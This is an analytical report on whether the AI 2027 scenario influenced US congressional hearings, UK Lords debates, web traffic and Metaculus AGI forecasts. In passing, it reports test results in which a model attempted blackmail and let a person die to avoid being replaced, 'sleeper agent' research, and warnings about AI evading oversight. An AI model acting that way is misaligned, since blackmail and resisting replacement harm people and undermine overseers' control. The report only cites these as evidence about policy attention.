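The abbreviation "AGI" occurs eleven times. Members used it nine times, five of them in the opening statement by Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat. Only three of the sixteen members present used the term, though a fourth, Ritchie Torres, talked about superintelligence. Clark said "powerful AI" and never "AGI", so a count of AGI mentions would leave out the most specific forecast anyone gave that morning.

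Members and witnesses drew on other material when they discussed the future of AI or its dangers:

| What they cited | Who raised it | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| A clip from *The Matrix* | Krishnamoorthi | A film from 1999 |
| A wish to "build a bunker before we release AGI" | Krishnamoorthi | Press reports from May 2025 about OpenAI's chief scientist |
| A model's attempt at blackmail | Clark, Neal Dunn | Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 |
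| A model that let a person die to avoid being replaced | Krishnamoorthi | An Anthropic experiment from the week before |
| "Sleeper agents", models with hidden behaviour | Dunn, Clark | Anthropic research from 2024 |
| Powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027 | Clark | Anthropic's own forecast |
| The Manhattan Project | Torres, Zach Nunn | The American programme to build the atomic bomb |

Four of the seven items came from Anthropic, which had a witness at the hearing. Dunn said he had read about the blackmail test in one of Clark's newsletters, which is direct evidence of how one piece of AI news reached a member of Congress. Three of the seven items were also less than two months old. Members may prefer recent news, which would have put a scenario from early April at a disadvantage.

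Clark didn't need *AI 2027* to arrive at his date, though it is the detail that looks most like something from the scenario. Anthropic had given the same window, late 2026 or early 2027, in a submission to the White House in March 2025, a month before the scenario came out. His description of powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" comes from an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in October 2024.

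Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, came closer to mentioning the scenario. He told members of Congress about a "San Francisco consensus" that very advanced AI may arrive sooner than anyone is prepared for. He may have been thinking partly of *AI 2027*, but also of *Situational Awareness* or the public forecasts of several AI companies. His main argument was that America is in two races, one with China for economic and military advantage and another toward superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time". He seems to have given Congress a speech he uses elsewhere, since the same argument appears in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk on military planning, along with a line about AI's architects buying bunkers.

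Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked the question that best matches the plot of *AI 2027*. He said that AI systems would soon be able to do their own research and development, and asked how America could use that ability while keeping it from China. Clark answered that nobody would want an AI system to design its successor if it occasionally tries blackmail. Beall said that an AI able to build its own successors was the "very clear red line". In *AI 2027*, AI becomes superhuman by building its own successors, but Aschenbrenner had described the same process a year earlier, and AI researchers had discussed it for decades. A more distinctive detail, such as the name OpenBrain or the term "superhuman coder", would have pointed to the scenario, but neither of these appears in the transcript.

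The written testimony doesn't mention *AI 2027* either. *Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025) gives the same date and describes the same blackmail test. Beall (2025) wrote of an "existential crisis" and a possible treaty with China, but at the hearing he used the milder phrases "a crisis" and "a discussion", so a count of the word "existential" depends on which version a researcher searches. *Testimony Before Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party* (Mahnken, 2025) stresses that it is hard, perhaps impossible, to predict how AI will develop and when people will adopt it. Thomas Mahnken heads a defence think tank, and his testimony shows that an AGI-serious hearing can include a witness who gives no date.

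Clark's written answers for the record, dated 10 September 2025, also do not mention the scenario. In *Questions for the Record*, he used a "2026-2027 window" for very powerful AI to argue against selling Nvidia's H20 chips to China. Jill Tokuda had asked the whole panel to answer in writing whether a country could lose control of its own AI, perhaps the question closest to the scenario's subject. Clark's document contains answers to Seth Moulton and Haley Stevens but none to Tokuda.

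Congress had heard about short timelines before 2025. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) told a Senate subcommittee that he and other leading researchers had revised their estimates of when AI would reach human levels of broad competence, which they had previously thought was decades or even centuries away. A researcher who started counting mentions in April 2025 would miss this testimony and could credit *AI 2027* with introducing an idea that senators had heard nearly two years earlier.

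### What peers cited in January 2026

One clear mention of the scenario comes from the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament. On 22 January 2026, Lord Pitkeathley of Camden Town asked how the government would prepare for the risks and opportunities of fast-advancing AI. The question he had tabled in advance did not mention *AI 2027*, but his follow-up referred to "the risks highlighted by analyses such as AI 2027", according to Hansard (2026), the official record. He asked how ministers were preparing and working with other countries, and whether the Lords could strengthen its own cross-departmental work while it had no specialist AI committee.

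Lord Leong, answering for the government, addressed the first part of the question in general terms. He said that the AI Security Institute studies the risks of the most advanced models and works with partners abroad through an international network on AI evaluation. He did not comment on the scenario, its dates or the missing committee. He could have given the same answer without Pitkeathley's mention of *AI 2027*, and he had described the same institute and network to peers two weeks earlier. Seven more peers asked questions after Pitkeathley, but none mentioned the scenario.

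Pitkeathley treated *AI 2027* as a credible account of risk, so the mention counts as a mild endorsement. It is not evidence of his timeline beliefs, because he did not repeat the scenario's dates or give any of his own.

Two longer debates that month show other influences that brought the subject to the Lords. On 8 January Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened a debate on whether advanced AI would remain safe and controllable. In his question, he quoted a warning by the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". Fairfax said that ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, had helped him prepare his speech, and Baroness Ritchie of Downpatrick credited briefings from its policy advisers. On 29 January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked the government to propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. He and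 Baroness Foster both thanked ControlAI, and Lord Clement-Jones said that more than 100 parliamentarians backed its UK campaign. Nobody named *AI 2027* in either debate, according to Hansard.

The table counts how many contributions mentioned each possible source of concern. It leaves out ministers and counts a peer once per session.

| Session | Contributions | *AI 2027* | ControlAI | MI5's warning | Anthropic |
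|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January | 12 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 22 January | 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 29 January | 10 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 30 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 11 |

Anthropic leads again, partly because peers quoted Amodei's warnings and partly because the company had reported a cyber espionage campaign that used its model. But the columns measure different kinds of influence. Peers quoted Anthropic as evidence, whereas Fairfax and Ritchie described help they had received with their remarks. ControlAI's five mentions are therefore better evidence of how the debates came about than Anthropic's eleven.

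The peers' requests also point to ControlAI. Fairfax wanted the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in the UK and seek an international ban. Foster made similar requests on 29 January. *AI 2027* recommends no policy, but ControlAI campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. People from the group proposed a long prohibition in *A Narrow Path* in October 2024, six months before the scenario was published.

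Even so, ControlAI did not create all of this concern. Fairfax said he had been interested in AI since reading a book about it in his twenties and had spoken on the subject in the Lords two years earlier. Clement-Jones had co-chaired a parliamentary group on AI for nine years. ControlAI may have had more effect on when these peers spoke and what they demanded than on whether they were worried.

Attention did not produce agreement either. In the debate on a moratorium, Lord Tarassenko thought one would be unenforceable, Lord Patel said moratoriums would not work, and Lord Markham worried that a one-sided halt would let North Korea or al-Qaeda get ahead. Baroness Bennett had said in the 8 January debate that there was a great deal of hype about AGI. Counting all these speeches as support for ControlAI's campaign would be badly wrong.

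The dates peers gave are not clear evidence of the scenario's influence either. Fairfax said superintelligence was possible as early as 2030, and Leong said some experts thought AGI could arrive by then. That year is close to Kokotajlo's median forecast as of January 2026, but it is also a round number that many other forecasters use.

### Process tracing

Process tracing tests a causal claim about one case by looking for the evidence that each rival explanation would leave. In what political scientists call a hoop test, a claim fails if something it requires turns out to be false. For example, if *AI 2027* gave Clark his date, neither he nor his company can have been using that date before April 2025. Anthropic had used it in March, so the claim fails. A "smoking gun", such as an email in which an aide suggests a question after reading the scenario, would strongly support a claim of influence,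 but its absence would prove little because most influence leaves no such email.

Bayes' rule shows how much a trace should change one's mind:

P(influence | trace) = P(trace | influence) × P(influence) / P(trace)

P(trace) is the chance of seeing the trace at all, with or without influence. The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose a researcher starts with a 20% belief that *AI 2027* influenced a particular speech. Influenced speakers have a 30% chance of citing it explicitly, and other speakers have a 2% chance. If the speech cites the scenario, the belief rises to

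(0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.02 × 0.80) = 0.06 / 0.076 ≈ 79%.

If there is no citation, the belief falls only to

(0.70 × 0.20) / (0.70 × 0.20 + 0.98 × 0.80) = 0.14 / 0.924 ≈ 15%.

The lack of citations in the June 2025 hearing is weaker evidence against the influence claim than it first seems, because the researcher expected most influenced speakers not to cite the scenario. Clark, for example, might have had reasons not to mention a story in which an American AI company loses control of its AI.

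Clark's written testimony, spoken statement and later answers contain no citation, but they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three, because they all came from the same company and made much the same case. Three independent documents without a citation would lower the belief from 20% to about 8%, so these three should lower it by less. The lack of a citation would be stronger evidence if the witnesses had different employers and views.

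The 79% depends mostly on the assumption that only 2% of uninfluenced speakers would cite the scenario. Pitkeathley may already have been worried about AI and needed a recent example. If 10% of uninfluenced speakers would cite it for that reason, his citation would raise the belief only to about 43%. The result also depends on what "influence" means. *AI 2027* clearly supplied a phrase in his follow-up, but it is much less clear that it led him to table a question about AI. His earlier questions, drafts and briefings would help to settle that. If he had been asking similar questions before April 2025, the claim that the scenario started his interest would fail a hoop test.

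The same reasoning can give a rough estimate of k, the number of the 30 January contributions that *AI 2027* influenced. At the illustrative citation rates of 30% for influenced peers and 2% for others, the expected number of citations is 0.30k + 0.02(30 − k). Setting that equal to the one citation observed gives k ≈ 1.4, or about 5% of the contributions. If the rates are instead 10% and 1%, k rises to about 8, or roughly a quarter. The data are also compatible with no influence, because at the 2% rate, 30 uninfluenced speakers would still have a 45% chance of producing at least one citation.

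*AI 2027* could therefore deserve a large share of the credit only if most of its influence did not show in the speeches. That could happen if ControlAI's staff used *AI 2027* in their briefings, or if it shaped the MI5 warning that Fairfax quoted. Either route would leave evidence. A researcher could ask ControlAI for the briefings it sent to peers in 2024 and 2025, and check whether the scenario's plot or terms entered them after its publication. Without such evidence, ControlAI's claim to credit for the debates of 8 and 29 January is much better documented than that of *AI 2027*.

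### What an official's own account proves

JD Vance, the US vice president, gave the best-known account of a senior official reading the scenario. In May 2025 he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, on Douthat's podcast, that he was worried about AI and had read "the paper of the guy that you had on". Douthat had interviewed Kokotajlo on the podcast a few days earlier. Vance did not mention "AI 2027" by name, so a keyword search would miss the most senior person known to have read the scenario.

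The remark is good evidence of exposure. Officials sometimes claim to have read things they only skimmed, but Vance also volunteered that he hadn't listened to the interview with Kokotajlo, an admission that someone trying to seem well informed might have left out. The remark is also some evidence of attention, since Vance brought up the scenario himself.

Vance's interview with Douthat is very weak evidence that *AI 2027* affected decisions. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, and Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. The characters in *AI 2027* face the same dilemma, but Vance did not need a scenario to think of it. In February 2025, before the scenario came out, he had told an AI summit in Paris that worrying about safety would not win the AI future. If reading *AI 2027* had changed his position, there should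 be some visible departure from that speech, but the administration's AI plan that July, *Winning the Race*, had the same main direction.

Bayes' rule shows why an official's mention of a scenario can be weak evidence that it changed a decision. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that 50% of officials who changed a decision after reading the scenario would mention having read it, as would 40% of those who read it and changed nothing. If 20% of officials who read it changed a decision, a mention would raise the probability that a particular reader did so only to 24%, because both groups mention it at similar rates. A dated draft that changed after an official read the scenario would be much stronger evidence, especially if the official explained the change at the time.

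Fairfax's thanks to ControlAI are a more useful self-report than Vance's remark because Fairfax named a specific act, helping to prepare a speech, and anyone can read the speech. But he did not say what he would have done without the help. An official asked that directly would have to guess, and people often don't know which of several things they read changed their minds.

### The UK government's own scenarios

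The UK government was writing AI scenarios before *AI 2027* existed. In 2023 the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, began work on its AI 2030 scenarios. That autumn it described five possible futures in a paper for the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. These range from highly capable, hard-to-control AI to AI that disappoints its users.

*AI 2027* came out about eighteen months after the 2023 versions, so they could not have cited it and it cannot have prompted the exercise. Without *AI 2027*, the British civil service would still have had a set of AI futures that included very capable systems by 2030, the same year that Leong mentioned to the Lords.

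If a later edition cited *AI 2027*, a researcher would need to compare it with the 2023 text. If officials had brought forward their dates or added a stage in which AI automates AI research, that would suggest that *AI 2027* had affected their planning, unless the change came from new models or other forecasts. If they had added a reference but left the five futures as they were, the citation would be evidence that they had read *AI 2027*, but not that they had changed their planning.

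## Search, website and readership data

A speech that names *AI 2027* shows that one person had come across it. Search and traffic data cover the much larger audience that does not appear in Hansard. They usually show which day people looked, but each source counts something different.

### What each source counts

Google Trends measures how common a search is relative to all other searches. By Google's own description, it takes a sample of searches, divides the number for a term by the total for the same place and period, and scales the result from 0 to 100:

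share(t) = searches for the term at t / all searches at t

index(t) = 100 × share(t) / highest share in the window

Suppose people in one country make 50,000 searches for "superintelligence" out of 100 million total searches in March, and 60,000 out of 150 million in April. The share falls from 0.05% to 0.04%, so the index falls from 100 to 80, even though the number of searches for the term rises by 20%. Total searches seldom grow by half in a month, so this effect matters most in comparisons across several years.

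The scale also depends on the terms and dates the user picks. The Google News Initiative's *Basics of Google Trends* shows that the values change when the user adds a second term for comparison. Extending the dates to include a later event can also change them. If "superintelligence" peaked in April 2025 and then had four times that share of searches in July 2026, extending the chart to July 2026 would lower the April value from 100 to 25.

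A term can reach 100 on Google Trends without being popular. People make more than 5 trillion Google searches a year, or about 14 billion a day, according to the company's marketing site, Think with Google. A term at its peak of 100 might account for only one in a million of those searches, or about 14,000 a day.

Wikipedia publishes the actual number of requests for each article on each day. These counts avoid some of the ambiguity of the abbreviation "AGI", since someone who opens the article on artificial general intelligence is probably not looking for information about adjusted gross income. But the counts begin only once the article exists, and they exclude people who get their answer from a chatbot.

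A site's own analytics record visits directly, usually through a script that runs when a page loads. These records count each browser as a "unique user", so someone who visits on both a phone and a laptop is counted twice. Similarweb (2025), a company that estimates web traffic, publishes figures for ai-2027.com that don't come from the site's own records. Video views count plays, so the total can include the same person several times, as well as people who soon stopped watching.

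### The figures for AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published its first figures a few weeks after launch, in its post on reactions to *AI 2027*. The team that built the website gave totals for 2025 in an appeal for donations. The most-watched video adaptation is Aric Floyd's *We're not ready for superintelligence* (2025). 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice and promotes work on AI risk, released it on YouTube on 9 July 2025. Chana Messinger, who works on the charity's videos, published the video's results in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (2025), and *New Video* (Messinger and Floyd, 2026) gives a later total.

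| Measure | Figure | Period | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors to ai-2027.com | Almost 1 million | First few weeks | Publisher's count |
| Views of the authors' interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel | 166,000 | First few weeks | View count reported by the publisher |
| Users of ai-2027.com | About 5 million | 2025 | Count by the site's builders |
| Page views on ai-2027.com | About 10 million | 2025 | Count by the site's builders |
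| Average visit to ai-2027.com | 2 min 45 s | October 2025 | Similarweb's estimate |
| Views of Floyd's video | 8.9 million | July to December 2025 | View count reported by the video's makers |
| Hours spent watching it | About 1.4 million | July to December 2025 | Reported by the video's makers |
| Views of Floyd's video | More than 10 million | By 10 March 2026 | View count reported by the video's makers |
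| People reached by articles, videos and posts about the scenario | About 100 million | 2025 | A guess by the site's builders |

The last figure is by far the least reliable. The builders had a reason to guess high, since they were raising money partly on the scenario's success, and their guess counts both people who saw a social media post and people who watched a half-hour video. The other rows can't be added to get a total audience either, because one person can appear in several of them.

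In October 2025, Similarweb ranked ai-2027.com 65,045th globally, but its page doesn't include a number of visits. The site of 80,000 Hours ranked 44,484th with about 988,000 visits, and that of Epoch AI, a research institute, ranked 123,050th with about 410,000. The scenario's site therefore probably had between 410,000 and 988,000 visits, which is a lot six months after launch.

The internal and external figures are slightly inconsistent. The builders' totals give two pages per user over the year, while Similarweb estimates 2.29 pages per visit for October. Every user makes at least one visit, so pages per user should be at least as high as pages per visit. Either October was unusual or one of the figures is wrong.

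### Visiting and reading

*AI 2027* runs to about 91,000 characters, or roughly 15,000 words, before the story splits into two endings, including the expandable notes. An adult reading at a typical pace of 240 words a minute would take about 63 minutes to read that much. The average visit lasts 2 minutes 45 seconds, long enough to read 660 words at that pace, which is about the length of the introduction.

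An average visit of 2.75 minutes could reflect a few people who read the whole text and many who only glanced at it. If everyone either read the whole text in 63 minutes or left at once, complete readings would make up 2.75 / 63, or 4.4%, of visits. The true share would be lower, since people who leave usually stay for at least a few seconds. If the site had at most 988,000 visits in October, there were at most about 43,000 complete readings that month. That upper limit is still far larger than the number of people who work on AI policy in any government.

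This estimate could be too low. A tool that times visits by their page loads can miss an hour spent on one page, and some people read a long text over several visits. The April audience may also have been more patient than October's. Similarweb's bounce rate, the share of visits that end after one page, was 49%, but it doesn't show whether the estimate is too low. Everything before the split is on a single page, so a visitor who reads all of it and then closes the tab counts as a bounce.

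People spent longer on Floyd's video than on the website. Its 8.9 million views totalled 1.4 million hours, or 9.4 minutes a view, and Messinger reported that the average view covered 29% of the video. If each of the site's 5 million users had made one visit of average length, they would have spent about 230,000 hours there in total. Even at two visits each, the video would account for three times as many hours as the text. A claim that *AI 2027* changed public beliefs is therefore largely a claim about the video, which came out three months after the scenario. Messinger wrote that 80,000 Hours lacked good data on who was watching or whether the video changed their behaviour.

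### Did searches spill over to "AGI" and "superintelligence"?

If the scenario drew people into the wider subject, searches for "AGI" or "superintelligence" should have risen along with searches for "AI 2027", and some of that rise should have lasted after searches for the scenario fell. Nobody appears to have published such a test for *AI 2027*, although Trends data are free and the design is fairly simple.

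Among possible control terms, "machine learning" could stand for general interest in AI, and "OpenAI" for interest in new models. If the researcher downloads "superintelligence" and a control term in the same request, both have the same denominator and the same scale, so dividing one index by the other cancels them out:

index(superintelligence) / index(control) = searches for superintelligence / searches for control

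This ratio can't fall just because people made more searches of other kinds, so it avoids the problem in the March and April example.

A suitable window would run from 6 February to 30 September 2025. That includes eight weeks before publication, the thirteen days before OpenAI released o3, the twelve weeks from o3 to the release of Floyd's video, and twelve weeks after the video. The figures below, which stop at the video, are invented:

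| Period | "superintelligence" | "OpenAI" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February to 2 April | 20 | 40 | 0.50 |
| 3 to 15 April | 30 | 40 | 0.75 |
| 16 to 30 April | 45 | 60 | 0.75 |
| 1 May to 8 July | 22 | 44 | 0.50 |

In this example, the ratio rises by half before o3 comes out, which is consistent with a spillover from the scenario. After o3, searches for both terms rise by half and the ratio stays the same, so that rise looks like general interest in new models. By May the ratio has returned to its starting level, so the spillover didn't last. A researcher who looked only at searches for "superintelligence" would see a rise from 20 to 45 and credit the scenario with more than doubling interest.

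People search for "OpenAI" so often that, in a direct comparison, "superintelligence" might round to 1, which could stand for anything from 0.5 to 1.5. It would be better to compare each term with a third one of middling popularity and combine the two ratios.

From 16 April, the result depends on whether searches for "OpenAI" accurately reflect the effect of o3. They may not, because news about Kokotajlo's scenario may have led people to search for his former employer, which would hide some of the spillover. The ratio could also overstate the spillover. ChatGPT's new image generator went viral in the last week of March, so searches for "OpenAI" were probably falling back just as the scenario appeared, which would raise the ratio even if interest in superintelligence hadn't changed. The finding would be more believable if using "machine learning" as the control term gave a similar result.

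In the United States, "AGI" also stands for adjusted gross income, a tax term, which would spoil the same test. The filing deadline was 15 April 2025, the day before o3's release, so searches for "AGI" would probably have climbed during the thirteen cleanest days whether or not anyone had read the scenario. The researcher could use searches for "artificial general intelligence" instead, or searches from Britain, where AGI isn't a tax term.

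The release of Floyd's video provides a second date to test, well away from o3. If searches for "superintelligence" rose after both dates, o3 could not explain the second rise. However, Meta announced its Superintelligence Labs on 30 June, which put the search term in the headlines, and xAI launched its Grok 4 model on the same day as the video. The video's audience also grew slowly, with about 178,000 views on its third day, only 2% of its December total. A gradual rise in searches is harder to tell from an existing trend than a sudden jump.

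### Ways to misread the data

*Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike in June*, a question on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, reports that Google Trends showed searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" rising sharply on 5 June 2025, staying high until 1 August, and returning the next day to their earlier trend of steady growth. The rise began 34 days before the release of Floyd's video, so anyone who compared late July with May could wrongly credit the video with it.

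One reply suggested that the cause was a European Commission consultation on its AI rules. The consultation opened on 6 June, a day too late, and six weeks from then would have been 18 July, two weeks before the drop. Automated searches or a change in how Google processed the data seem more likely, because public interest rarely starts and stops so abruptly. Google removes most automated searches from Trends but keeps some so that the people running them don't learn they were detected.

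Google also adds random noise to protect privacy. The noise is most noticeable for rare searches, and terms with very few searches appear as 0. This is a problem for research on policy attention, since the most relevant searches would come from a few thousand people around Westminster or Capitol Hill. A spike in searches for "AI 2027" in Washington could be noise, and there could be real searches even when the graph stays at 0. Averaging several downloads helps if their errors are independent. In that case, if one download is typically off by 8 points, the average of 16 would be off by about 2.

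The search term "AI 2027" is also ambiguous, because people looking for an AI conference in 2027 or share price forecasts for that year may type much the same words. Such searches will probably become more common as the year approaches, so a rise in late 2026 would be poor evidence of renewed interest in the scenario.

Repeat visits inflate some measures more than others. Google Trends drops repeated searches by the same person over a short period, but someone who searches weekly is still counted each week. Page views and video views include repeats. A researcher who wants to know how many people a scenario reached should therefore start with unique users, although this measure counts browsers rather than people.

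The audience may also have already been interested in AI. The four sites that Similarweb listed as most similar to ai-2027.com in October 2025 were LessWrong, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, METR and the Alignment Forum. Readers of those sites mostly had views on AI timelines before the scenario came out. The list is only indirect evidence about visitors, because Similarweb bases similarity partly on search keywords. But if such readers made up most of the traffic, the site could have had many visits without changing many people's views.

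Floyd's video probably reached more newcomers. 80,000 Hours announced it in a newsletter to 500,000 people, many of them presumably interested in AI risk, but only about 4% of the video's traffic came from outside YouTube. The proportion of people who clicked on it also rose as YouTube showed it to a wider audience. YouTube's recommendations still favour people who seem likely to enjoy a video about AI, so the viewers were not a cross-section of the public.

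### What these data can rule out

Search and traffic data are useful mainly because they record what people did at the time. Someone who answers a survey in 2026 may not remember when they first heard of *AI 2027*, but a server log gives the date and hour of each visit. If almost nobody in a country visited the site until May, the scenario probably didn't cause a change in that country's newspapers in early April. Google Trends charts covering 30 days or more use Coordinated Universal Time, so an evening announcement in California falls on the following day.

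The data also limit how large a direct effect on the public could have been. *AI 2027* was not among Search Engine Journal's list of the ten top trending searches worldwide in 2025, though Gemini was first and DeepSeek sixth. If each of the 8.9 million views of Floyd's video came from a different American adult, the viewers would make up about 3% of American adults. If one in ten of them changed their mind, national opinion would move by about a third of a percentage point, far too little for a poll of 1,000 people to detect. The real figure would be smaller, since many viewers live elsewhere and some watched twice. A five-point shift in American opinion in late 2025 would therefore need another explanation, unless the scenario reached many more people second-hand.

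Traffic is a weaker guide to influence on officials, because one reader can matter a great deal but JD Vance, for example, would count as a single user among 5 million. The site's logs might still help if they include visitors' networks. The AI Futures Project could then count visits from the UK Parliament's network before the Lords debates of January 2026. If there were none, peers and their staff probably hadn't read the scenario at work, though they could have read it at home or learned about it from a ControlAI briefing.

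## Movements on forecasting platforms and among forecasters

Forecasts are better evidence of what people believe about AGI timelines than server logs, which can show that someone opened *AI 2027* but not what that person then believed. A forecaster states a timeline belief on a known day and can revise it later. Metaculus, a website where anyone can sign up and predict future events, has one long public record of these forecasts. *AI 2027*'s authors and some of the forecasters who worked with them also publish their predicted dates and usually explain why those dates changed.

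### What the Metaculus medians measure

When a question asks for a date, each forecaster spreads probability over many possible dates. Metaculus combines these forecasts into a community prediction by taking a median that gives recent ones more weight. Suppose three people chose 2035 long ago and two chose 2028 this week, and each recent forecast counts double. Then 2028 has 4 of the 7 units of weight, so the median is 2028 even though three of the five forecasters chose 2035. A few active users can therefore move the median while everyone else's forecast stays the same.

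The easier of Metaculus's two main AGI questions is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). To qualify, a single unified system must pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person through conversation. It must also learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, do well on the maths section of the American SAT, and score at least 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns.

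Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) has stricter criteria. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces them, and they include passing a two-hour Turing test with images and audio, averaging at least 90% on a broad set of exam-style questions, and having the robotic skills to assemble a scale model of a Ferrari from instructions.

Neither question's target matches a milestone in *AI 2027*. A reader convinced that AI will automate AI research in 2027 might still expect AI to be unable to assemble the model Ferrari until 2031. At one point before autumn 2025, the weakly general question's median was December 2026, three months before the scenario's superhuman coder appears, so a forecaster who adopted the scenario's dates had little reason to move that forecast earlier. The scenario could have shortened forecasts more on the harder question, where the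 median was about 2030 or later.

### The two series since 2022

| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 2033 | – |
| 9 December 2022 | 30 October 2027 | – |
| March 2023 | About 2025 | About 2033 |
| Before December 2024 (1,523 forecasters) | 21 October 2027 | 31 July 2032 |
| Before autumn 2025 (1,554 forecasters) | 11 December 2026 | – |
| Probably early 2025 | – | Mid-2030 |
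| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | – |
| By 20 October 2025 | 9 May 2027 | October 2033 |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 4 November 2025 | 10 November 2027 | – |
| 15 March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

The biggest change came years before *AI 2027*. The Decoder reported a median of January 2026 for the easier question, which it said was about 25 years earlier than the forecast in early 2020. Between April and December 2022 alone, the median moved more than five years earlier. ChatGPT was released only nine days before the December reading, so most of that move probably came before the release.

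Forecasters couldn't always explain shifts in the forecasts. In the comments on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023), one person saw a break in the series around December 2021 but couldn't think of any AI result from that month that would explain it. Another fitted a line to the predictions since the start of 2022 and found the forecast date moving 16 years earlier each year, which implied AGI on October 31, 2023. A researcher who used that line as the counterfactual would conclude that every later event, including the publication of *AI 2027*, had pushed the forecast later.

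The scenario came out on 3 April 2025 and o3 on 16 April, and the closest readings are too far apart to separate their effects. The last reading before the scenario is probably the mid-2030 median for the harder question, which Longterm Wiki takes from a blog post. The post discusses o3, but OpenAI had announced the model in December 2024, so the post was probably written before the scenario came out. The next reading is from 31 August. Metaculus charts the history of each question, so a researcher could compare the medians on 2 and 15 April directly.

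That comparison could detect only a fairly large effect. In October 2025, a quarter of the probability in the forecast for weakly general AI lay between 26 January 2026 and the median of 9 May 2027, a span of 468 days. If a scenario moved 1% of the weighted forecasts from after the median to well before it, the median would come forward by roughly 468 / 25, or 19 days. Moving 10% would bring it forward by about six months. Between 30 October and 4 November 2025, the median moved by 24 days with no new scenario to explain it, so a three-week change in April would be weak evidence of an effect.

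The median forecast for the harder question moved from mid-2030 to October 2033 during a period that probably includes the publication of *AI 2027*. If the scenario pulled those forecasts earlier, other factors more than offset its effect.

### How long forecasters expected to wait

A later median doesn't by itself mean that forecasters expect a longer wait, because time has passed too:

change in expected wait = change in median date − time elapsed

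| Date of reading | Weakly general median | Days until the median |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 596 |
| 4 November 2025 | 10 November 2027 | 736 |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | 759 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 312 |

From 31 August 2025 to 26 July 2026, 329 days passed and the median moved 492 days later, so the expected wait grew by 163 days. Most of that growth, 140 days, came in the first nine weeks.

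This counts against the claim that *AI 2027* permanently shortened these forecasters' timelines. If it had, and nothing else had changed, the wait should have stayed below its earlier level. But the figures don't exclude a brief effect, because the median could have fallen sharply in April 2025 and recovered by the end of August, before the table's first reading.

They also don't rule out that *AI 2027* kept the median from moving even later. Suppose that without the scenario, the July 2026 median would have been 31 December 2028. The actual median was 23 August 2028, so the scenario would have made it 130 days earlier, even though forecasters expected a longer wait than they had the previous summer.

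The latest Metaculus reading reverses the trend. In the 92 days to 26 October 2026, the median moved 355 days earlier, which shortened the wait until the median date by 447 days. Compared with the reading on 31 August 2025, 421 days earlier, the median is 137 days later but the wait is 284 days shorter. A researcher would therefore have reported in July that timelines had lengthened since the summer after the scenario came out, but in October that they had shortened.

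The fall between July and October 2026 is still weak evidence that *AI 2027* influenced forecasts, because the scenario was already more than fifteen months old when the fall began. Recent AI results are a more obvious explanation. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AGI forecasts, says in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that September, though mathematicians have yet to validate the result formally. The AI Futures Project had also published *AI 2040: Plan A* by mid-August, so even if a scenario contributed to the fall, it may not have been *AI 2027*.

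### Other reasons a median moves

One reason the median moved later is that time passed and AGI didn't arrive. Some forecasters think that, until AGI arrives, its chance of arriving in the next month stays the same. Their expected wait never changes, so their median date moves one day later every day. If everyone on Metaculus thought this way, the passage of time would account for 329 of the 492 days by which the median moved.

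Other forecasters have a fixed spread of dates and rule out the early ones as they pass. When the Metaculus question on weakly general AI had 1,554 forecasters, the community gave a 25% chance of one by 10 September 2025, 50% by 11 December 2026 and 75% by 5 October 2029. If 10 September 2025 arrived with no such system, and forecasters had learned nothing else, they would drop the first 25%. Their new median would be the old 62.5% point, halfway through the remaining 75%. That point falls between late 2027 and May 2028, depending on the shape of the curve.

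The median ten days before that date was 19 April 2027, at least half a year earlier than this calculation predicts. Something seems to have offset the passing of time. It may have been *AI 2027*, o3 or another sign of fast progress, or many forecasters may not have updated their forecasts to rule out dates that had passed. On 26 October 2026 the community still gave a 25% chance to dates before 23 September 2026, more than a month earlier. Some of those forecasts must be out of date, unless the forecasters think an existing system already qualifies and Metaculus will recognise it later.

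The median can also move when new people join. If five forecasters say 2027, 2028, 2030, 2035 and 2040, their median is 2030. If two readers of *AI 2027* then sign up and both say 2027, the median becomes 2028, though nobody has changed their mind. The scenario would have affected Metaculus by recruiting people who already had short timelines. Between autumn 2025 and July 2026, the number of forecasters on the weakly general question rose from about 1,700 to 1,800. Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts.

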